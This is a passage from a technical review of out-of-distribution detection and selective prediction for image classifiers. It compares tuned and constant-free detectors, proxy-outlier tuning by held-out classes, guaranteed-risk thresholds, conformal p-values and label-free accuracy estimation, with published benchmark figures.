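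But VarRatio did clearly worse than other detectors in some individual tests, which the averages don't show. For near OOD images on CIFAR-100, it reached 76.5%, compared with 78.9% for GEN and 78.1% for MSP. On MobileNetV3, it scored 2.5 points below GEN and 1.7 points below the maximum logit, which needs no tuning.

Park and colleagues' compilation covers four ID datasets but uses only ResNets. It includes their own detector FOLD, which has a normalisation constant and measures how sharply the energy score curves around an image's features. FOLD-R and FOLD-A add activation shaping. The compilation does not include VarRatio or Mahalanobis++. The table gives the highest average AUROC in each group, in percent.

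| ID data | Best constant-free score | Best tuned detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Relative Mahalanobis, 91.40 | FOLD, 92.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Relative Mahalanobis, 82.00 | FOLD-R, 82.22 |
| ImageNet-200 | Maximum logit, 87.83 | FOLD-A, 89.68 |
| ImageNet | Maximum logit, 84.33 | ASH, 88.71 |

Tuned detectors lead on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on ImageNet, but no single tuned method is best on every one. ASH is best on ImageNet but scores 77.4% on CIFAR-10, 12 points below MSP. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, SCALE, another tuned method, averaged 86.2%, below plain energy at 89.6%. Their own detector, Anti-coh, had the best AUROC, at 91.6%, but energy had the lowest FPR95, by 0.3 points.

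Scaled cosine similarity doesn't appear in any of these recent comparisons, which use already trained classifiers. Its strong results come from tests on CIFAR networks against older methods, so they can't be compared directly with VarRatio's.

Access to the training data can limit the choice further. VarRatio and the Mahalanobis scores need the training features, and they also need the class labels, except for the subtracted term of relative Mahalanobis. A hospital that buys a classifier from a vendor may receive neither features nor labels. The constant-free scores it can still compute are MSP, the maximum logit and energy. Of these, only MSP stayed near 80% on all four ImageNet networks above.

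## Setting constants from in-distribution data alone

On ResNets, the detectors that beat every constant-free score used constants tuned on OOD images. Someone deploying a detector without such images can try to set its constants from ID data, usually by making artificial outliers, called proxy outliers, and tuning on those. Mondal and colleagues tested three kinds of proxy on five detectors with one to seven constants.

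### What the constants control

Four of the five detectors are activation-shaping methods, which alter the features $z$ before computing the energy score. ReAct caps every feature at a constant $\tau$:

$$\text{ReAct}(z)_i = \min(z_i, \tau)$$

OOD images often produce a few unusually large features, which can make the classifier look confident. Capping each feature at $\tau = 3$ turns the features (1, 2, 20) into (1, 2, 3). A very high $\tau$ caps nothing, while a very low one erases differences the classifier relies on.

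ASH has one constant, a percentile $p$, and sets all features below that percentile to zero. In ASH-B, the variant tested here, the remaining features all get the same value, chosen so that their total matches the original total. At the 50th percentile, (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes (0, 0, 6, 6).

The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, divides each feature vector by its length but otherwise leaves it unchanged. It scores an image by the distance to its $K$-th nearest training image. With $K = 1$, a single odd training image can make similar outliers look in-distribution. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so at $K = 500$, the top of the search range, the $K$-th neighbour of an ordinary image may belong to another class.

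VRA has three constants, a lower limit $\alpha$, an upper limit $\beta$ and a boost $\gamma$:

$$\text{VRA}(z)_i = \begin{cases} 0 & z_i < \alpha \\ z_i + \gamma & \alpha \le z_i \le \beta \\ \beta & z_i > \beta \end{cases}$$

PLF generalises this to any curve made of three straight pieces. Two of its seven constants place the breakpoints, two set slopes and three set heights. One slope may be negative, so a larger feature value can give a smaller output.

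Trying every combination of ten values per constant takes ten trials for ReAct but ten million for PLF. Mondal and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next values to try. PLF's many constants also let it fit quirks of the particular outliers it is tuned on.

### Tuning without any outliers

Generalized ODIN, which Hsu, Shen, Jin and Kira proposed in 2020, uses no proxy at all. Its network divides each class score by a number that it computes from the image, which replaces ODIN's hand-set temperature. The size $\varepsilon$ of the pixel shift remains. The method picks the value that gives the highest total confidence $S$ on a set $V$ of ID validation images:

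$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in V} S(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_\varepsilon$ is the shifted image. The rule relies on ODIN's observation that the shift raises confidence more on ID images than on OOD images, but we cannot check this for a given $\varepsilon$ with ID data alone. Suppose a small shift raises average confidence by 1.0 on ID images and 0.2 on OOD images, and a larger shift raises it by 1.2 on ID images and 1.1 on OOD images. The rule picks the larger shift, although that shift widens the gap between ID and OOD confidence by only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the small one.

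### Noise, perturbations and mixtures

Proxy outliers let a deployer measure separation directly, but someone has to decide how to make them.

| Proxy | Its own constants | What it assumes about OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Noise level $\sigma$ | They look like static |
| Adversarial perturbation | Step size $\epsilon$ | They lie a small step from ID images |
| Mixed ID features | Mixing share, noise weight | They lie between known classes |
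| Held-out classes | Number of classes $M$ | They resemble classes from the same dataset |

For the noise proxy, Mondal and colleagues draw every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation $\sigma$ set to 32, 64 or 128, then clip the values to the range 0 to 255. About a third of the values end up at 0 or 255 when $\sigma = 128$, but almost none do when $\sigma = 32$, so these settings produce rather different images.

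The adversarial proxy changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.005, 0.01 or 0.1. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after this change, so using such images tunes the detector to flag tampered images, which may have little to do with recognising an unknown animal.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build proxies in feature space. Their score, LogitGap, measures how far the largest logit stands above the others. With the logits sorted as $L_{(1)} \ge L_{(2)} \ge \dots$ and the sign flipped so that higher means more likely OOD, it is

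$$s_{\text{gap}}(x) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} L_{(j)} - L_{(1)}$$

The constant $N$ says how many logits to include. Classes that have nothing to do with an image contribute mostly noise, so a very large $N$ hurts. To choose $N$, the researchers take 100 ID images and mix the features of pairs:

$$\phi_{\text{proxy}} = 0.3\, \phi_i + 0.7\, \phi_j + \beta\, \eta$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. They pick the $N$ for which the average of the second to $N$-th logits differs most between proxies and ID images. The largest logit drops out of the criterion because it doesn't depend on $N$.

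A large difference in averages does not guarantee good detection, because the spread of the scores matters too. If the scores follow bell curves, a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 92%. A gap of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2 gives only 66%, yet it ranks higher under the criterion.

The mixture also has its own constants. Liang and colleagues set the noise weight $\beta$ to 0.8 for ImageNet and a 100-class subset, but to 0 for subsets of 10 and 20 classes, so anyone with a different dataset has to guess which value to use.

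In their ImageNet test, the selection rule barely improved on a fixed $N$. The test used CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. The rule chose $N = 88$ out of 1,000 classes and reached an average AUROC of 79.4%, compared with 79.2% for a fixed $N$ of 200 and 77.2% for the maximum softmax probability. Nearly all the gain over the maximum softmax probability therefore came from the score itself. The fixed $N$ follows a published default of 20% of the classes when there are many and 50% when there are few. That default rests partly on OOD results, since performance on three OOD datasets was stable in that range.

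### Holding out training classes

Real photographs of real objects seem a more natural substitute than static or averaged features. A labelled training set contains plenty of them if the classifier is retrained without some of its classes. Mondal and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Choose several candidate values of $M$, the number of classes to hold out.
2. For each $M$, draw $M$ classes at random and train a copy of the classifier on the rest. Repeat this $R$ times with new draws.
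3. For each copy, draw $B$ tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the retained and the held-out classes.
4. For each $M$, search for the constants $c_M$ with the highest AUROC averaged over all copies and tuning sets:

$$A_M(c) = \frac{1}{RB} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \text{AUROC}_{ij}(c)$$

5. Draw fresh tuning sets and recompute $A_M(c_M)$ for each $M$.
6. Keep the constants from the $M$ with the best result, and use them with the original classifier, which was trained on all classes.

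Averaging in step 4 reduces the influence of any one draw of classes. Step 5 is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the fresh images come from the same held-out classes and pass through the same retrained copies. It can detect whether the constants overfit particular images, but not whether they overfit particular classes. Lee and Kang's "within" protocol falls short of whole-dataset hold-out in the same way.

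Step 6 assumes that constants carry over from the copies to the original network. This is plausible for ASH's percentile, which has no units, but less certain for ReAct's cap or PLF's heights. Those are absolute feature values, and a retrained network may produce larger or smaller features. VRA and PLF reduce the problem by placing their limits and breakpoints at quantiles of the ID features.

The main drawback is the retraining. On CIFAR-10, the experiments used five values of $M$ with ten draws each, which required training 50 extra networks. CIFAR-100 required 80, ImageNet-200 12 and full ImageNet 30 for each architecture. Mondal and colleagues report roughly half an hour per experiment on a workstation. They consider this manageable for image classifiers but a possible obstacle for segmentation and large language models. Lee and Kang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in 8 minutes and a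 large Wide ResNet in 57, so training 80 copies would take about 11 hours for the ResNet-18 and 76 for the Wide ResNet.

Some deployers can't use the method at all because they don't have the training data. Pretraining on a larger collection can also spoil the method, because the copies may already have been trained on the held-out classes.

### Results against noise and perturbations

Mondal and colleagues tested the three proxies on OpenOOD's datasets, using ResNet-18 for both CIFAR sets and ImageNet-200. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the test datasets, for tuning on noise, adversarial perturbations and held-out classes, in that order.

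| Detector (constants) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6 | 79.8 / 81.8 / 81.5 |
| ASH (1) | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8 | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0 | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4 | 83.0 / 82.4 / 82.7 |
| KNN (1) | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6 | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.5 | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6 | 71.0 / 71.0 / 71.3 |
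| VRA (3) | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2 | 81.0 / 80.4 / 81.1 |
| PLF (7) | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3 | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9 | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4 | 80.0 / 77.8 / 80.8 |

Held-out classes gave the best average for VRA and PLF in all ten comparisons, sometimes by several points. For the detectors with one constant, they were best in only five of fifteen comparisons, and in none for ASH. This supports the paper's main claim that the method helps most when there are many constants to set.

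The ranking by average reverses on some datasets. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the paper's text reports that held-out classes gave the best PLF result on all five OOD datasets, but its results show this for only three. Noise did better on the other two, by 0.1 points on OpenImage-O and by 5.1 points on Textures (95.4% against 90.3%). Textures contains close-up photographs of surfaces, which probably have more in common with noise than with a held-out class such as a dog breed.

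Tuning on noise worked poorly in other cases. PLF tuned on noise reached only 51.8% on MNIST digits with CIFAR-100 as ID data, hardly better than guessing. KNN has only $K$ to set, yet tuning on noise lowered its performance by eleven points on the ImageNet ResNet-50, so a bad proxy can hurt even a detector with one constant.

### Results against real tuning images

Beating noise is a modest achievement. Mondal and colleagues also compare their AUROCs with published AUROCs for the same detectors tuned on OpenOOD's designated sets of real photographs. The table shows how many points the AUROC changes on near and far OOD data when held-out classes are used instead.

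| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +0.42 / +0.55 | −0.25 / +0.37 | +0.63 / −1.42 | +0.06 / −1.03 |
| ASH | +2.72 / +2.22 | +0.19 / −1.25 | −0.43 / −1.21 | +0.05 / −0.48 |
| KNN | −0.14 / −0.19 | −0.27 / +0.04 | +0.02 / −1.67 | +0.38 / −0.25 |
| VRA | −1.51 / −0.51 | −0.57 / −0.27 | +0.10 / −0.97 | −2.46 / −3.04 |
| PLF | −2.99 / −2.03 | +0.11 / −0.26 | +0.46 / −3.27 | +1.26 / −3.37 |

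The paper calls the results generally comparable, which is fair for the three detectors with one constant but too generous for VRA and PLF. Without real tuning images, PLF's score falls from 89.74% to 86.75% on near OOD data for CIFAR-10. On far OOD data for ImageNet, it falls from 95.27% to 91.90%, so the share of image pairs that PLF ranks wrongly rises from 4.7% to 8.1%. The detectors that lose most without real tuning images are also those for which held-out classes most clearly beat the other proxies.

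The results on the two ImageNet benchmarks suggest why. Held-out classes did better than real tuning images in eight of ten near-OOD comparisons but in none of the ten far-OOD comparisons. The best constants for near outliers need not be the best for far ones, although Mondal and colleagues expected that a detector able to spot held-out classes, which they treated as hard examples, would also spot easier outliers. A missing ImageNet class comes from the same dataset as the ID images, so it carries little information about inputs of a different kind.

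The published ImageNet results have a small advantage because OpenImage-O was used for both tuning and testing. This overlap can't explain all of PLF's loss on far ImageNet data. The far average covers three datasets, so PLF would have to lose about ten points on OpenImage-O to account for the whole loss. But PLF tuned on held-out classes scores 91.0% on OpenImage-O, and adding ten points would put it above 100%.

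### Comparing tasks of unequal difficulty

The choice of $M$ in step 6 has a more basic problem. Changing $M$ changes both the classifiers and the outliers, so the tasks differ in difficulty. The difference between $A_{10}(c_{10})$ and $A_{40}(c_{40})$ therefore depends as much on how hard each task is as on how good the constants are.

Suppose that $c_{10}$ reaches an AUROC of 88% with ten classes held out and 83% with forty, while $c_{40}$ reaches 87.5% and 85%. The procedure compares 88% with 85% and keeps $c_{10}$. Yet $c_{40}$ does better on average over the two tasks, 86.25% against 85.5%. (The paper's text speaks of minimising a loss and its formula of maximising it. The example assumes that the highest AUROC wins, but reversing the rule would only make it favour the hardest task.)

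The published results provide no evidence that the rule finds good values. On ImageNet-200, the reported results for ASH and PLF match those for the option of ten held-out classes, which had the lowest test average of the four options for both detectors. The results for KNN match an option that tied for the lowest average, and those for VRA match the best option. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ASH again got the worst of six options, while KNN got one that tied for the best.

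These misses were small, at most about 0.9 points in the cases above, and Mondal and colleagues take the small variation across $M$ as evidence of robustness. That holds for most of the detectors, but for PLF the choice of $M$ moved the average by 2.2 points on ResNet-50 and 2.4 on MobileNetV2, so a better rule would be useful. One option is to score every candidate $c_M$ on the held-out tasks for all values of $M$, which needs no further training. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each task, and no one can tell from ID data which task most resembles deployment.

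The comparison with noise and perturbations has the same flaw, because Mondal and colleagues choose $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ with the same rule. If that rule picks the highest AUROC, it favours whichever noise level is easiest to detect. Many different constants may score close to 100% at that level, which leaves the search little basis for choosing between them. Noise and perturbations might do better with a different rule.

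### An independent trial on CIFAR-100

Lee and Kang used held-out classes to set $\alpha$, the constant in MahaVar. They report that on CIFAR-100, the tuned detector performed worse than VarRatio, their constant-free score, and that the chosen $\alpha$ varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes were held out.

Falling short of VarRatio is weak evidence against the method, because MahaVar fell slightly short of VarRatio on a new OOD dataset even with $\alpha$ tuned on real OOD datasets. We shouldn't expect any proxy to do much better than real outliers.

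The tenfold swing is more worrying because the choice of held-out classes can determine the constant. Averaging over ten draws, as Mondal and colleagues do on CIFAR-100, should reduce it. The swing may also have little effect on detection, because AUROC can be nearly flat over a wide range of $\alpha$. Lee and Kang give no AUROC for the trial and do not say how many draws they used, so the trial is a warning about stability, not a full replication.

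The practical alternative for a deployer is a score that needs no tuning, such as VarRatio. On what appears to be the same public ResNet-50, VarRatio averages 88.2%, while ASH tuned on held-out classes averages 88.4% after 30 extra training runs. The other four detectors average between 82.6% and 86.6%.

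## Selective prediction with a threshold set from in-distribution labels

Proxy outliers are guesses about inputs that a deployer has not seen. Selective prediction does not need these guesses as long as inputs stay in-distribution (ID), because the system should reject inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and a labelled ID set already contains examples of them. The deployer can count these errors and choose a threshold so that few of the system's answers are wrong.

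### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose the system answers an input $x$ whenever its score $s(x)$ is at most $t$. If $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer and $y$ the correct class, then

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P\big(s(x) \le t\big), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = P\big(\hat{y} \ne y \mid s(x) \le t\big)$$

Moving $t$ from the strictest value to the loosest traces the risk-coverage curve. For example, if the classifier gets 150 of 1,500 labelled ID images wrong, the risk at full coverage is 10%. If the 1,000 images with the lowest scores include 10 of those errors, the curve passes through 1% risk at 67% coverage. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

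Rejecting more inputs usually lowers the risk, but not always. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots the risk-coverage curve of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate public ImageNet classifier, with MSP as the score. No MSP threshold brings the error rate below 5%, and at low coverage the error rate rises as the system rejects more inputs.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

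An error rate of 1% among 1,000 labelled images might be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use an upper bound on the true error rate. If the system accepts $n$ labelled inputs and gets $k$ of them wrong, the bound $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer when the true error rate is $b$. At any higher error rate, that probability would be below $\delta$. With 10 errors among 1,000 accepted cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1.7%. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, gives 4.9%. Even with no observed errors, it takes 299 accepted cases to bring the bound below 1%.

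This calculation is valid for one threshold fixed beforehand. Trying twenty thresholds and keeping the best-looking one creates twenty chances for a bound to fail. If each bound fails with probability 5%, the probability that at least one fails could be far above 5%. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried corrects for this, because the individual failure probabilities then add up to at most $\delta$.

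Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by trying few thresholds. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), takes a target error rate and $m$ labelled ID inputs that the classifier did not train on:

1. Sort the inputs by confidence.
2. Try the threshold in the middle of the remaining range and count the accepted inputs and the errors among them.
3. Compute the bound $b$ with $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
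4. If $b$ is below the target, accept more inputs next time, and otherwise accept fewer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ trials, then return the last threshold and its bound.

With 1,500 labelled inputs there are 11 trials, so each bound uses a failure probability of 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. The bound for the same 10 errors among 1,000 accepted cases rises from 1.7% to about 2.1%. A deployer could instead choose the threshold on one batch of labels and compute a single uncorrected bound on another, but each batch would be smaller.

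The guarantee holds regardless of the score's quality, but a poor score reduces coverage or leaves the final bound above the target, so the deployer has to check the returned bound. The search also relies on risk falling as the threshold tightens, and it can miss the best threshold when this doesn't hold, as on EfficientNet's curve.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with MSP and $\delta = 0.001$. They set thresholds on about 5,000 labelled images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet, and measured error on the same number of other images. The table shows the percentage coverage on these test images.

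| Guaranteed error rate | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7 | 21.3 | 23.2 | 25.9 |
| 5% | 96.0 | 44.5 | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| 10% | not needed | 59.5 | 59.5 | 65.0 |
| 20% | not needed | 77.8 | 81.5 | 86.8 |

The test error stayed below the bound in all 38 reported runs, including those that counted an ImageNet answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. On the harder datasets, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 2% meant refusing about three quarters of ordinary images.

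### A p-value for foreign inputs

Fresh ID inputs can also give a finite-sample guarantee for OOD rejection, and this one needs no class labels. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare the score of a new input with the scores of $n$ ID inputs that played no part in building the detector. Their scores run the other way, but when a high score means OOD, the p-value is

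$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

With 999 ID scores, of which 19 are at least as high as the new one, $p = 20/1000 = 0.02$.

This works because a new ID input's score and the 999 others are 1,000 independent draws from the same distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The p-value is 0.02 or less exactly when the new score is among the 20 highest, which has probability 20/1000. Ties can only lower this probability. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored above all 999 would get an impossible p-value of zero.

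Rejecting inputs with $p \le 0.02$ therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. This rule is the earlier quantile threshold with a small correction that makes the guarantee exact. The probability that an input is OOD also depends on how common OOD inputs are and what scores they receive, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the input is 98% likely to be OOD.

The 2% is an average over the sets of 999 inputs that the deployer might have collected. The false-alarm rate varies across these sets according to a beta distribution, and for 95% of them it falls between about 1.2% and 3%. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for a stated share of calibration sets. With 1,000 ID scores and a 90% guarantee, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the system rejects fewer inputs, both ID and OOD.

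A deployer may care more about what share of the flagged inputs are false alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, limits the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged. For a limit of 10% on a batch of $M$ inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.1k/M$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

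The procedure needs many ID scores. In the earlier batch of 10,000 images, 100 are foreign. With 999 ID scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 images reach that value. About ten ordinary images will reach it by chance, so about 90 of the 100 foreign images must score above all 999 ID scores. With 9,999 ID scores, ten images above all of them would be enough.

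Pooling p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers is riskier because all the p-values depend on the same ID scores, so they tend to be too low or too high together. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's classical test, run at a nominal 5%, raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

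### Errors that neither guarantee covers

SGR bounds the error rate on accepted ID inputs, and the conformal threshold bounds the false-alarm rate on ID inputs. Neither bounds the share of OOD inputs that the system misses. For example, random scores give valid conformal p-values, but rejecting inputs with p-values of at most 0.02 would then catch only 2% of OOD inputs.

Missed OOD inputs can push the error rate above the guaranteed limit. Suppose the system answers 7,920 ID images with 1% error, which is about 79 mistakes, and also accepts 50 images of classes it never learned. It gets all 50 wrong, so the error rate among accepted images rises to 1.6%. A deployer can combine an OOD threshold with SGR, but should fix the OOD threshold first, on separate data, and then run SGR on the labelled images that pass it. The error guarantee then applies to the ID inputs that the combined system answers.

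A change in the ID inputs also breaks the guarantees. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran SGR on CIFAR-100 with a target error of 15%, using a score from an extra network trained to predict the classifier's reliability. The guarantee held on ordinary test images, but the error rate exceeded the target when they blurred or otherwise corrupted the images. A smaller $\delta$ only delayed this.

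### Which score finds the errors

Since any score gives a valid threshold, the choice of score mainly affects coverage. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from OOD detection, selective classification and related fields on six image datasets. They tested on ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unseen breed) and entirely new classes.

They argue for AURC over AUROC because some scores require a change in training, which changes the classifier's errors. A change that adds easy-to-spot errors improves the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers while making the system worse. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, the extra network in the SGR test, had a better AUROC than MSP averaged over 50 random dropout passes. Its AURC was worse on both datasets because training with dropout had made the classifier used with MSP more accurate.

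No method beat the softmax baselines across the full range of failures. The table gives the AURC, in percent, of MSP and the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer. For the new-class test, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong, so it measures only how well a score separates new-class images from correctly classified ID images.

| Test data for CIFAR-100 classifiers | MSP | Mahalanobis |
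|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.00 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 6.90 | 8.34 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis score roughly doubles the average error on unseen varieties, where many images look unusual but still get the right label. The paper concludes that OOD scores do better mainly on far OOD data. These results don't fully fit that conclusion, since Mahalanobis does better on CIFAR-10's classes, which count as near OOD, and worse on house numbers. On held-out animal species in camera-trap photographs, it does much worse than MSP (36.0% against 26.7%).

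Jaeger and colleagues also found that numerical precision affects MSP. Accurate networks produce top probabilities so close to one that many round to exactly one, which loses their order. With 32-bit numbers, this affected 82% of CIFAR-10 test images on the transformer. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%. Without this switch, a new score can look better than MSP only because of rounding.

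### Repairing confidence with one constant or none

Cattelan and Silva reach a more favourable conclusion about alternatives to MSP. They tested scores computed from the logits of 84 public ImageNet classifiers and found a clear improvement over MSP for 58 of the classifiers.

MSP can fail when a network spreads a little probability over many irrelevant classes. Consider two images and 1,000 classes. The first image has a top logit of 8 and 999 logits of 1. The second has logits of 8 and 7.5, with the other 998 at −3. MSP is 0.52 for the first and 0.62 for the second, so the second looks safer even though its top two logits are close. The logit margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, has no constant to tune and is 7 for the first image and 0.5 for the second.

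Cattelan and Silva's best score has one constant, $p$. It subtracts the average logit $\bar{L}$ and divides the largest remaining value by a measure of the size of all of them:

$$s_p(x) = - \frac{\max_c L_c - \bar{L}}{\big( \sum_c |L_c - \bar{L}|^p \big)^{1/p}}$$

A larger $p$ gives the small values less influence. With $p = 5$, the fraction is 1.00 for the first image and 0.89 for the second, so this score also ranks the first image higher.

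Rescaling AURC so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1 makes it possible to compare classifiers of different accuracy. On this scale, EfficientNet-V2-XL gets 0.440 with MSP, 0.194 with the logit margin and 0.169 with the tuned $s_p$. The network reaches 2% error at 55% coverage with $s_p$, but at no coverage with MSP. On the older VGG16, MSP is best at 0.184, compared with 0.205 for the margin and 0.202 for $s_p$.

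The next table shows the average improvement over MSP across all 84 classifiers, on the same scale.

| Score | Labelled images used to set constants | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | none | 0.000 |
| Logit margin | none | 0.055 |
| $s_p$ with $p$ fixed at 5 | none | 0.068 |
| $s_p$ with $p$ tuned per classifier | 500 | 0.067 |
| $s_p$ with $p$ tuned per classifier | 5,000 | 0.069 |

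Tuning $p$ is barely better than fixing it at 5, and slightly worse with only 500 labels. But these averages assume that the deployer returns to MSP whenever the new score fails to improve on it by at least 0.01, so VGG16 counts as zero rather than as a loss. Choosing between the two scores requires labels, even if the score itself has no constant to tune.

That requirement matters less here than in OOD detection. Anyone who sets an error threshold already has labelled ID inputs, and the classifier's mistakes on them are examples of the errors to avoid. The value of 5 also comes from performance on ID labels, so it does not depend on assumptions about outliers. The maximum logit works reasonably well as an OOD score on ResNets, but it did not meaningfully improve selective prediction on any of the 84 classifiers.

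The conflict with Jaeger and colleagues probably comes from the networks and scores they tested. They trained their own classifiers, including a VGG network, and tried neither the logit margin nor $s_p$. Cattelan and Silva found that MSP fails mostly on underconfident networks. They suspect the cause is modern training techniques such as label smoothing, which sets the correct class's target slightly below 100%, but they leave the question open. Anyone deploying a public network should at least compare MSP with the logit margin on labelled data.

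The improved ranking also held under moderate changes to the images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on clean ImageNet images to 58.9% at the second of five corruption levels. Rejecting inputs could restore 80.8% accuracy, at 52.3% coverage with MSP and 58.6% with $s_p$. But finding the threshold that does this requires labels for the corrupted images.

### What limits a selective classifier

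After the repair, the 84 classifiers ranked almost the same by AURC as by accuracy. A better confidence score can therefore improve a network's selective prediction up to the level its accuracy allows, but improving it further requires a better classifier.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates the causes of the remaining gap. It compares a classifier at each coverage with an ideal one that predicts perfectly and ranks inputs by their true probability of a correct answer, and attributes the difference to four sources:

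- **Ambiguous inputs.** If 10% of inputs fit two classes equally well, even the best classifier errs on 5% of all inputs. With a perfect ranking it could avoid these errors up to 90% coverage, but beyond that it has to accept some ambiguous inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which gives the same four-part account, notes that real data always contain such cases.
- **A limited model.** The classifier may be worse than the best possible one, which lowers its accuracy before any rejection.
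- **Ranking errors.** Confident mistakes mix with hesitant correct answers. The training recipe can cause this, as it did in the CutMix network of Li and colleagues.
- **Too few labels.** The error in estimating the threshold and the selective accuracy shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled inputs, so halving it takes four times as many.

A deployer who cannot retrain the network can reduce only the last two. Collecting labels helps with both, since the deployer can use them to find which score ranks errors best and to tighten the bound on the error rate. But if most of the gap comes from ambiguous inputs, searching for a better score will do little to reduce it.

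### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Once inputs change, the old labels no longer show how often the classifier is right on the new ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from labelled ID data and unlabelled deployment inputs. ATC sets a confidence threshold $u$ and estimates accuracy as the share of deployment inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds $u$.

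We can use the labelled data to set $u$ so that the fraction of ID inputs scoring above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those inputs. If the classifier is right on 90% of ID inputs, $u$ is set so that 90% of them score above it. If 84% of deployment inputs score above $u$, the estimated accuracy on deployment inputs is 84%. Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on shifts that included corrupted images, re-collected datasets and new subgroups of known classes.

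The inputs above $u$ need not be the ones that the classifier gets right. For any $u$,

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{above } u) - P(\text{wrong and above } u) + P(\text{right and below } u)$$

ATC keeps only the first term, so it is exact when the other two cancel. Matching makes them cancel on ID data, but a shift can make either one larger than the other. If a new camera lowers the contrast, the classifier may become less confident without making more mistakes, and ATC will underestimate its accuracy.

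Foreign classes cause the opposite error. Suppose 80% of deployment inputs are ID, the network is 90% accurate on them as before, and the other 20% belong to classes absent from training. If half of the foreign inputs exceed $u$, ATC estimates an accuracy of $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%$. The true accuracy is 72%, because every answer on a foreign class is wrong. The estimate is therefore too high when the network assigns high confidence to foreign inputs, which is also when MSP fails to reject them.

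Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal every failure. If a hospital changes its definition of a diagnosis but the scans look the same, confidence stays the same while accuracy falls. Measuring disagreement between separately trained classifiers also needs no new labels, but it would miss this change too. Labelling a small random sample of the new inputs would reveal it, and the binomial bound would again give an upper limit on the error rate.

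## Detectors trained on unlabelled deployment inputs

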